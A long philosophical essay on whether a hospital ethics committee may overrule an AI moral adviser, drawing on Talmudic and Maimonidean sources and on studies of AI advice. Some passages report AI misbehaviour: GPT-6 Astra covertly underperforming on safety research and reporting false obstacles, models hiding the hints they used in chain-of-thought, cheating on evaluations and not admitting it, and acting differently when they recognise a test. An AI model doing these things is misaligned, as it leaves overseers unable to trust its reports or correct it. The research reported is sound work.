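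Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found much the same with a more serious question. In May 2023 they asked 1,269 people about the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing the stranger, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022, soon after its release. The researchers included ChatGPT's argument for some participants and removed it for others, and they named the source as either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The table gives the percentage in each group who judged it right to push the stranger.

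| Named source | Advice to push, with argument | Advice to push, no argument | Advice not to push, with argument | Advice not to push, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference, but including an argument made no detectable difference. When the advice came from ChatGPT, the gap between people advised to push and people advised not to was 43 points with an argument and 54 points without one.

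Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find moral dilemmas so uncomfortable that they take any way out and look for a justification afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but found the same words more plausible. The researchers read this as rationalisation. They reject the opposite explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found it plausible, on the ground that participants were assigned to groups at random. But random assignment makes the whole groups alike, and these ratings come only from the people who chose to follow the advice. The evidence for rationalisation is therefore weaker than the evidence that arguments made little difference.

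These experiments imply that people can treat an AI that gives reasons as if it gave only a verdict. The sages could separate the arguments from the verdict, since the arguments came from Rabbi Eliezer and the verdict came from heaven. An AI delivers both in one reply, and a reader may not know which changed her mind. Asking her won't settle it, because participants in Study 3 mostly denied that the chatbot's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answers, even though a recommendation without reasons did change them.

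A hospital committee may well do better than this. Krügel's participants spent about five minutes on the task for $1.25, whereas the committee has an hour, seven people who can challenge each other, and a patient's life at stake. But if two members switch to Ben after reading the AI's reasons, those reasons may not be why they switched.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The committee discovered the influence of Ben's donation by deleting a line and asking again, and researchers test faithfulness in a similar way. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, a 2026 article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. Claude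 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for picking wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often made up justifications for those answers.

That measure may be too harsh. Exame also reports a 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava show that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Leaving out an influence is also less serious than inventing a reason, although the committee would want to know about either.

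In a more recent case, a model kept a moral concern from its users. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did less work when a task looked like AI safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In a test with matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

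In *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports OpenAI's analysis of that six-point gap. When the researchers excluded the runs in which the model openly refused, the gap was still 5 points. It fell to 0.75 points only when they also excluded every run whose written reasoning contained even a passing ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct the research and thinks the model was most likely too cautious. If so, a moral worry changed what the model did while its users read about technical problems. An adviser like that would serve an ethics committee badly, because the moral worry is what the committee is asking about.

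Asking the AI whether it has given its real reasons would give the committee only a weak check. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models and caught all of them cheating. When the testers asked about it, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The test covered computer tasks, not moral advice, but it gives some reason to doubt what a model says about itself.

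Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the research behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One change is that models can do more without writing anything down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes.

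Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by studying how developers build models. Better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and later training can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A moral adviser that can reach its verdict without writing anything could compose its reasons afterwards for the reader.

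None of this affects the AI's record of correct verdicts. The reviewers at the hospital scored only which patient the AI chose, so it would have scored 90 out of 100 even if it had invented every explanation. Unfaithful reasons make the AI more like the heavenly voice than it appears to be, because its verdicts have a good record but its arguments don't show how it reached them.

### Whether the argument survives questioning

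The committee can also question the AI about its argument, as the sages presumably questioned Rabbi Eliezer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested this on nine AI models with 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferable answer. Each model gave a verdict. A judge model then identified the type of argument the model had used, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the standard critical questions for that type, adapted to the dilemma. Two judge models scored the replies on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The researchers did this for both the reasoning each model wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave afterwards.

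Most of the arguments held up. The judges found at least one outright failure in 18.2% of the defences they scored, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of these. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cases. They usually faltered by hedging under questioning, turning a firm claim into a claim about what might be true. Henselmans and colleagues point out that this isn't always a fault, because a person who hears a good objection ought to qualify what she said.

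The comparison between the models' reasoning and their later justifications covers eight of the models. It leaves out GPT-5.4 because its developer encrypts its reasoning. Depending on the model, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning on 20% to 42% of the dilemmas. Justifications appealed to consequences about twice as often as the reasoning did. A committee that read only the justification could spend its hour questioning an argument that had little influence on the verdict.

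Those figures may overstate the mismatch. The judge model had to give each text a single label, so a text that combines several arguments could get a different label even if nothing was hidden. For two of the models, the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning, generated by the developer's own system. Whatever the size of the mismatch, if an argument survives questioning, that is evidence that it is good but not that it produced the verdict, because an adviser can defend a verdict well with arguments that didn't lead to it.

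### Reasons that people cannot follow

So far the AI's reasons have been short enough for the committee to read. The reasons of an adviser that is better than people at moral questions might run to thousands of pages or depend on distinctions nobody on the committee can grasp. Rabbi Meir's colleagues could not fully grasp his reasoning either. By not adopting his views, they kept the law within their own understanding, but if he was the best mind of his generation, they also missed some correct rulings.

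Mathematicians can use a computer to check a proof that people cannot check themselves. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read carefully, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People who rely on such a proof do not have to follow the argument, but they do have to accept the basic axioms, trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they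 think it means.

A computer could check a moral argument too, up to a point. The AI's case for Ben might look like this.

1. Anna and Ben need the bed equally and would benefit from it equally.
2. When patients' needs and benefits are equal, the one who has waited longest should have the bed.
3. Ben has waited longer than Anna.
4. Therefore Ben should have the bed.

Nobody doubted that the conclusion follows from the premises. The members who voted for Anna reject the second premise because they think her children should count, and a proof checker cannot determine whether they are right. The AI might derive that premise from a deeper one, such as that a hospital owes the same to every patient whatever their family circumstances. The members would then disagree about the deeper premise. Unlike mathematicians, who mostly agree on their axioms, people who disagree about a moral question often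 disagree about the starting points.

Formal checking would still be useful for a very long argument. It could reduce thousands of pages to a list of premises and guarantee that the conclusion follows from them. A member who wanted to keep her vote for Anna would then have to say which premise she rejects. Discussing that premise would be much better than discussing whether the machine is clever.

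Two difficulties remain. First, somebody has to translate words such as "need" and "benefit" into symbols, and the computer cannot check whether the translation matches what people mean. Second, most moral arguments weigh considerations against each other instead of deducing a conclusion. In the tests by Henselmans and colleagues, about 70% of the arguments weighed a course of action in light of values. A new fact can overturn such an argument. To turn one into a strict proof, the AI would need a premise such as "Ben's longer wait outweighs Anna's responsibility for her children", which is the question the proof was supposed to settle.

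Another proposal is to have a second AI look for flaws, or to have two AIs debate while people judge. Henselmans and colleagues note that debate has helped judges find the right answer in reading, mathematics and coding, but there researchers could check the results against an answer key, which they would not have for a contested moral question. The first AI's reasons may also mislead the second. In a security simulation that Exame describes, one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions and missed 19% of the violations. When it could also read the other model's full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI did not explain why, but a plausible story can evidently distract an AI from what happened, as it can distract a person.

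No tool yet checks moral arguments the way Lean checks proofs. If the committee cannot judge the premises or how the AI weighed the considerations, the AI's reasons, however long, help it no more than the voice's silence does, and it has to decide whether to take the verdict on trust.

### Hills and Enoch on taking moral advice on trust

Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever accept moral advice without knowing the reasons for it. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong. Someone with that understanding can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to a similar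 case. Eleanor couldn't say whether her friend's view also rules out eating fish.

Hills thinks that people ought to aim for understanding, because acting well means doing the right thing for the right reasons, and someone who doesn't know the reasons can't do that. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai apply this point to AI advisers. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window and let her see for herself. They want moral advisers to do the equivalent of pointing to the window, partly because people who only follow instructions may lose the skill of judging, as drivers who depend on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. If the AI then became unavailable, these people would be no better at moral decisions than before, and perhaps worse.

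David Enoch's reply focuses on the people a decision affects. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), he argues that somebody who is unsure what is right should try to reduce the risk of doing wrong, and that deferring to a person who is more likely to be right reduces that risk. Someone who refuses to defer for the sake of their own moral achievement makes others bear the risk. Enoch can accept that understanding is valuable and still say that it isn't valuable enough to justify wronging somebody.

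In the hospital case, the AI's past record in disagreements suggests a 75% chance that Ben should have the bed. If the committee keeps to its vote because its members understand the reasons for choosing Anna but not those for choosing Ben, they benefit from acting on their own understanding, and Ben probably dies as a result. He could fairly complain that they had put their moral development ahead of his life. Eleanor's decision about her own diet is different, at least if following her friend's advice would make little difference to anyone else. Hills's view is more attractive when the person who makes a mistake is the one harmed by it, or when there is time to learn the reasons before acting.

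Defenders of understanding have a better argument about the long run. People who can no longer judge moral questions cannot notice when their adviser starts giving bad advice. If all seven members always defer, they all repeat the AI's opinion and nobody is left to catch its mistakes. Enoch can accept this, because losing the ability to check the adviser increases the risk of doing wrong later. But the argument supports practising on past cases, or reaching a view before consulting the AI, more than it supports overruling good advice tonight.

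Enoch's argument also depends on knowing that the adviser is more reliable, and the committee's only evidence for that is the reviewers' testimony. If the record is sound, his argument about the bed is stronger than Hills's. Hills gives the committee a strong reason to ask for an explanation and try hard to follow it, but she does not give a good reason to let Ben die because the committee failed to follow the explanation.

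### What a hearing changes about the right to refuse

An AI that gives reasons is more like Rabbi Eliezer than like the heavenly voice. The sages heard his case at length before they dismissed the voice, so a committee that refused even to read the AI's reasons would not be following their example.

Most of the commentators' grounds for disregarding a heavenly voice would not justify the members in disregarding the AI's argument either. The Ran let judges disregard a voice because it left the arguments as they were, but the AI may offer an argument that the judges have not considered. Heller and Abravanel objected to rulings that came from outside human reasoning, but if the members examine the AI's argument and find it convincing, it becomes part of their own reasoning, just as a proof becomes a student's own once she can follow it, even if someone else thought of it first.

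The best excuse for refusing to listen to the AI is that listening can be dangerous. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which leading AI models were more persuasive than well-prepared human experts in live debates. If people also tend to follow a recommendation whatever the reasons for it, an hour with the AI might change votes without improving them. That risk is a reason to take precautions. The committee voted before it consulted the AI, so it can compare its views before and after. Members who switch can explain the argument in their own words, without looking at the screen, and say what fact would make them switch back. A member who can't do this has probably deferred to the AI. She may have been right to defer, but the others should count her vote as the AI's opinion rather than as an additional one.

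Once the committee has checked the AI's reasons, its case for refusing the advice depends on what it found. Suppose the AI said that Anna has relatives who could look after her children, and the committee discovers that she doesn't. It can reject advice that rests on a false claim without appealing to the sages, but it should correct the error and ask again. If the AI then chooses Anna, the disagreement is over. If it still chooses Ben, the claim about the relatives did not decide the matter, and the committee has found a flaw in the AI's explanation but not in its verdict.

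The case is harder if the members find no error and still prefer Anna because they give more weight to her children than the AI does. The Ran would probably let them keep to their vote, since they still favor her by their own reasoning. But after the sages rejected Rabbi Eliezer's arguments, the voice told them that he was right, and the AI's record poses the same challenge to the committee. In most of the earlier disagreements, the reviewers sided with the AI against a committee that had presumably found its own reasoning convincing too. The members' failure to be persuaded is therefore weak evidence that the AI is wrong, because they would probably feel the same way if the mistake were theirs. To refuse at that point, they need either a reason to think that the record is a poor guide to this case or a rule that lets them decide even when they are probably wrong.

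## Testing whether the adviser is reliable

The sages could not score the heavenly voice as the reviewers scored the hospital's AI, but Jewish law has a test for someone who claims to speak for God. Maimonides describes it in *Foundations of the Torah*, the opening part of his code. A would-be prophet must live as a prophet should and predict what will happen. People then wait to see whether he is right, and if he gets even a small detail wrong, he is a false prophet. In the introduction to his commentary on the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, Maimonides adds that people should suspend judgment until the man has been right repeatedly, not just once or twice.

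He also considered which predictions can test a prophet. Diviners get some things right, so partial success doesn't show that someone is a prophet. A prophecy of disaster can fail without discrediting the prophet, because God may relent, as He did when Jonah announced the destruction of Nineveh and its people repented. But God never withdraws a promise of good fortune that a prophet has announced in public, so if such a promise fails, the prophet was false.

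People have to obey a prophet who passes the test, even if he tells them to break a commandment for a time. Elijah, for example, broke the ban on sacrificing outside the Temple when he made an offering on Mount Carmel. But if the same prophet says God told him how to settle a disputed point of Halakha, Maimonides calls him a false prophet and makes the claim a capital offence. A later commentary, the Kessef Mishneh, adds that this applies even if the ruling is correct. Maimonides writes elsewhere that if a thousand prophets of Elijah's rank took one side of a legal question and a thousand and one sages took the other, the law would follow the sages.

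Maimonides's reason for this is the one Rabbi Joshua gave, that the Torah is not in heaven. On his view, a prophet could have a perfect record and still have no say in the law. One might instead argue that the prophet was tested in the wrong subject, since foreseeing a drought doesn't show that he knows about ovens. That objection wouldn't apply to the hospital's AI, because the reviewers tested it on choices like tonight's.

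### How much a record proves

One commentator on Maimonides put the number of trials at three. To see what three successes show, suppose a source gets a fraction *p* of all questions wrong and its errors are independent. The chance that it answers *n* questions without a mistake is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any error rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

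| Questions answered without an error | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A source that was wrong 63% of the time would still get three out of three questions right about once in twenty attempts. Three successes therefore can't rule out a 63% error rate, though they don't make it likely. In Bednarsh's illustration of the Ran, the sages decide correctly in 99.9% of cases. They would need almost 3,000 cases without a mistake to show this.

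Three trials are more useful than the table suggests when the predictions must be detailed, because they can separate a prophet from a guesser, even though they cannot show that the prophet hardly ever errs. Someone who guesses whether it will rain tomorrow has roughly an even chance of being right, so about one guesser in eight would pass three such trials. If each prediction must also name the hour and the village that floods, a guesser might have one chance in a hundred each time, and one in a million of getting all three right. The hospital's cases lacked this detail. Each had only two options, so a coin toss would have got about half of them right.

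The hospital's AI made 10 mistakes in 100 cases, which by the usual 95% standard is consistent with a true error rate of about 5% to 18%. The 20 disagreements matter more tonight, and the reviewers sided with the AI in 15 of them. That is consistent with a true rate of 51% to 91%, so the odds of three to one against the committee could really be close to even, or as high as ten to one. With four times as many cases in the same proportions, the range would shrink to about 64% to 84%. The uncertainty is a reason not to rely heavily on the three-to-one figure, but it is hardly a reason to prefer the vote for Anna, because even at the bottom of the range the AI is slightly more likely to be right than the committee.

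These figures also apply to tonight's case only if it is like the earlier ones. Suppose the patient had young children in only four of the disagreements, and the reviewers sided with the committee in three of those. Four cases prove very little, but they would justify a closer look at how the AI treats parents. The committee should decide which cases are relevant before it sees how they came out, because people who want to ignore unwelcome advice can usually find an excuse in the record.

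A record can also go out of date. Maimonides forbids people to keep testing a prophet who has proved himself, and a proven prophet can vouch for his successor without any test, as Elijah did for Elisha. AI developers can't exempt their models from testing in these ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. If the supplier replaced the hospital's model last week, the 100 cases tested only the old model.

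### The missing answer key

All of this arithmetic assumes that the reviewers were right about which verdicts were correct. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, explains why that is a problem in *Sarah McGrath*, an interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, without knowing any meteorology, and customers can judge a cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, disagree about many moral questions, and somebody can only use her own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable. The calibration problem is that nobody can find out the moral facts without relying on the kind of judgment they want to test.

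McGrath thinks that moral questions have correct answers. Her working hypothesis, which Phillips (2020), in *Moral Knowledge*, quotes from her book of the same name, is that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge. She thinks that deferring to a moral expert is in principle no worse than deferring to a physicist, but the difficulty is finding the expert.

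Pierson points out that a person with poor moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who share his mistakes, whereas someone with no sense of direction can still recognise a good navigator by whether they reach the destination. If the hospital's reviewers give too little weight to a patient's children, they will give high marks to an AI with the same fault, and its score of 90 out of 100 will partly measure how closely its judgments match theirs.

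Checking the adviser's qualifications does not solve this problem. Singer proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, have the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that attentive undergraduates would qualify, and that professors who meet every condition still contradict each other. A good language model would probably qualify too. Cholbi argues that the conditions for moral expertise depend on moral theory. If so, a utilitarian and a Kantian could each apply their own standards correctly and certify different experts.

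One reply is to test advisers on moral questions that people have settled. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, a response to McGrath's earlier work, argues that supporters of gender equality and marriage equality can already reject the idea that their opponents are just as likely to be right. An AI that defended slavery would rightly fail such a test. Passing would be weaker evidence of reliability, because the modern writing used to train a model contains the accepted answers. A harder test is whether the model can reach such answers before most people do. Jeremy Bentham took the suffering of animals seriously before most people did, and John Stuart Mill was similarly early on the position of women. McGrath allows that a run of such successes would count in favour of the utilitarian thinking they shared. To test an AI in this way, researchers would have to train it only on texts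 from before opinion changed, or wait some decades to see whether its present views become accepted.

Consistency is easier to check. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats it as a minimum for any reliable adviser. If an AI gives opposite answers to the same question, people can know that at least one is wrong without knowing which. If its verdict changes in 20% of cases when only the wording changes, at least 10% of its answers must be wrong, because each of those cases includes at least one wrong answer out of two. But consistency doesn't show that an adviser is reliable. An adviser that always gave the bed to the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent, but would have no good reason for its choice.

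Advisers also make factual claims, which people can check in the ordinary way. McGrath separates pure moral deference from cases where the other person simply knows more facts. A student who accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst is relying on the historian's knowledge of what each of them did. In the hospital, the AI said that relatives would look after Anna's children. If it makes many such predictions, the hospital can follow them up and score them like weather forecasts. This would help in cases that depend on the facts, but the members who agree with the AI about the relatives and still prefer Anna disagree with it about how much her children should count.

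McGrath's own suggestion goes further. Suppose you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and you came to agree with the friend on most of them after more thought and experience. It is then reasonable to think the friend is probably right about the questions you still disagree about. The hospital could try this by giving the committee its 20 old disagreements with the AI again after six months, without showing which verdict was the AI's. Members might come to agree with the AI for bad reasons, such as having grown used to the way it talks, so the test would be fairer if they heard no new arguments from it in the meantime.

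McGrath concludes that ethics differs from weather forecasting only in degree, since people do get some feedback about their moral views, though less directly. That seems right. These checks can expose a bad adviser and give fair evidence that an adviser is good, but a score of "90 out of 100" still depends partly on the moral views of whoever did the marking.

### What researchers measure instead

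Researchers have no answer key for moral questions, so they measure things that are easier to observe than correctness, such as how good the advice seems to its readers. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports a result of this kind, which does not establish that the model's advice is correct.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a student in an introductory philosophy course had written the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers, and they did not tell participants that a machine was involved. Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on almost every measure, including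 how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. But in one of the cases, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, and both passages call this wrong. People can reach that verdict without an adviser, so the ratings for this case reflect how well each writer explained it.

A pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* used harder material, 20 dilemmas from the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Participants compared the usefulness of GPT-4's advice with that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The researchers first showed GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so that differences in style would not decide the comparison. This was sensible, but readers can still find bad advice useful, especially if they follow recommendations just as readily when no reasons are given.

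*MoReBench* (2025) relies on experts instead and deliberately ignores the model's verdict. Zhu and Lazar took their philosophers' lists from it. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit. An AI judge decides which criteria a model's written reasoning meets.

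*MoReBench* checked whether its marking favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, experts wrote strong essays for opposite conclusions, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, too close to tell apart. A test of reasoning ought to give this result, but it also means that a strong case for Anna and a strong case for Ben would get about the same mark, so the committee cannot learn from a high score which of them should have the bed.

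*MoReBench* also found that a model's results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it reasoned about moral questions. Proving famous theorems therefore doesn't show that an AI's moral advice is reliable, just as foreseeing a drought didn't show that the prophet's was.

The marks depend a good deal on who writes the criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but Zhu and Lazar suspected that many of the philosophers' criteria were narrower. They had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria and propose new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposals. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar marked the same answers against the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

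The answers had not changed. A critic could object that two of the tested models had rewritten the marking scheme, although Zhu and Lazar held them to the benchmark's own rule. After the rewrite, even the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, so the revised benchmark hardly separates strong advisers from weak ones. Revising the marking scheme moved scores by 18 points, more than the 10 points by which the hospital's AI beat the committee.

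### Rewording the question and changing the case

Researchers can test consistency without deciding which verdict is right. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, all from 2025 or earlier, judged who was at fault. The researchers then altered the posts without changing the underlying conflict, and for a smaller sample they altered how they asked the question.

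| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail, or one sentence added or removed | 7.5% |
| A cue meant to win or lose sympathy | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions | 22.5% |
| The format, with free advice instead of a fixed list of verdicts | 55.0% |

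When asked an identical question three times, the models failed to repeat their verdict in 8.3% of cases on average, so the effect of trivial edits is no larger than noise. The effect of the point of view is real, though the 24.3% figure combines retellings in the third person with first-person retellings that leave out the forum's jargon. If neither kind of retelling changes who was at fault, at least 12% of the verdicts were wrong. The figure for free advice is less certain, because another model had to judge which verdict each reply amounted to, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

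Models that reasoned at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when only the way of asking changed. Verdicts were least stable in unclear cases. Those that blamed everyone or no one changed 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one side, and a model that gave different verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly was also more likely to change its verdict when the wording changed.

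The hospital's record therefore depends on how the questions were worded as much as on the AI. If the reviewers scored answers to a form that said "Patient A or Patient B?", the record is little help in predicting what the AI will tell a member who types out Anna's story in her own words. The committee has time tonight to describe the case several ways, with the names swapped and the order reversed. If the AI keeps choosing Ben, at least its choice doesn't depend on the wording. If its answer changes, this is probably one of the cases in which it is least reliable, and the overall odds of three to one are too high here.

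Some changes ought to alter a verdict, though. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, mention a law-abiding person who would never smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for his own child. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to do some good, and wrote versions that spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly or replaced a stranger with a relative. The options and the physical outcomes stayed the same. Across 22 models, most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

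A survey of 132 people found that they also shift, but for different reasons. People shifted most, by about 12 points, when the person in trouble was close to them, whereas the largest shift for most models came when the text spelled out the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily react as they did to the new versions. Evidently, an adviser can do well on familiar cases and still respond to an unusual one in a way its record didn't predict.

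Whether either group was wrong to shift is a moral question, so the calibration problem arises again. The members who voted for Anna think that being the mother of two small children is a reason to give her the bed. If they are right, an AI that gives the same answer whether or not she has children is stable but mistaken.

### When the adviser recognises the test

Knowing that he is being tested doesn't help a prophet, because he can't make the events he predicts, such as rain, happen. At most, he can tamper with the evidence. In a story from the Jerusalem Talmud, Jeremiah predicts that his rival Hananiah will die within the year. Hananiah dies on the last day of the year, but he has told his sons to hide his death until the next year so that Jeremiah will seem to have been wrong.

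An AI under examination has more control, because the examiners are scoring its own answers. It may also notice that it is being tested and choose its answers accordingly. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during an audit and linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

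Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave worse. The Argentine news site Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real work. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 points. Their results seemed to depend heavily on what they thought the examiners wanted. When the model guessed the purpose of the test correctly, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so that it should ignore what it read, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models are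 a small sample.

These tests concerned how models carry out tasks, and a moral adviser might behave differently. But its guess about what the examiners want would matter even more. An AI that worked out that the hospital's reviewers cared about waiting times could score well by favouring whoever had waited longest, and its record would then show how well it had judged what the reviewers wanted.

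OpenAI reports that models which did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a distorted test can still help someone choose between two models. This helps the committee little, because it has to choose between a model and its own judgment. The hospital can score advice that the AI gave in real consultations, before anyone knew that reviewers would look at it. If somebody instead fed the AI 100 old files in one afternoon, it might well detect that it was being tested.

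### What a good record does to the right to refuse

Nissim Gaon thought that the voice might not have expressed God's real opinion of the oven. Testing the adviser is the proper answer to a refusal based on that kind of doubt. A committee that has never seen the AI's record can say that it has no idea whether the AI is any good, and leave its vote unchanged. Once it has the record, it has to name a defect: the reviewers were biased, the disagreements were too few, the hospital's questions differed from the test questions in wording or in the cases they covered, the supplier has changed the model, or the AI recognised the test. Somebody can investigate each of these claims, and if the investigation finds nothing, the committee no longer has that excuse for refusing.

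But people who trust an adviser can still doubt one of its verdicts. Maimonides says that if a prophet who performs impressive wonders tells people to worship idols, they should reject him, because reason is more certain than what they have seen. A calculation gives the same result for less extreme cases. Suppose an AI that is right nine times in ten on yes-or-no questions tells the hospital to take a ventilator from a patient who is recovering and would die without it. If the members are 99% sure that this is wrong, the odds that they are right are 99 to 1 before they hear the advice. The AI is nine times as likely to approve of a right act as a wrong one, so its advice cuts those odds to 11 to 1, and the members should still refuse.

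That argument works only if the 99% confidence is justified, and people who feel certain about a moral question are often wrong. The committee can't use it for Anna because its members were right in only 80 of 100 cases, which gives starting odds of 4 to 1 that Anna should have the bed. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the committee's, the same calculation changes those odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The record of disagreements gives a 25% chance without that assumption.

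Test results cannot undermine a refusal that already grants that the adviser is right. The Ran, Heller and Abravanel all defended refusals of this kind, and Maimonides' prophet has no vote even after passing every test. Someone could refuse on these grounds while accepting that the AI is right 100 times out of 100. So as the evidence for an adviser improves, those who want to overrule it have to rely more and more on a rule about who decides.

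Testing can still show how many extra mistakes such a rule leads to. Over the 100 cases, always following the committee would have led to ten more mistakes than always following the AI. The Ran could defend the sages' authority because he thought the wisest people in each generation seldom err. Anyone who uses his defence for this committee has to apply it to people who, by the reviewers' count, choose the wrong patient one time in five.

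## Settling who wrote the norms and who may decide

A rule about who decides needs a source of authority. The hospital's rules give the decision to the committee, but somebody at the hospital wrote those rules and could change them. The sages traced their rule to God, which makes the oven story an odd precedent, because God had given them the right to overrule him.

### Rabbi Joshua's argument from God's own text

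In a passage that Sefaria reproduces beside the story, the Talmud scholar Daniel Boyarin writes that Rabbi Joshua "is arguing with God from God's own text". Boyarin thinks that when God said in Deuteronomy that the commandment is not in heaven, God gave up any right to interpret the Torah, whether as its author or as a divine voice. On this reading, Rabbi Joshua is holding God to a grant God has already made, rather than rebelling. Posen Library's introduction to the story likewise describes God as handing over the Torah together with the authority to interpret it.

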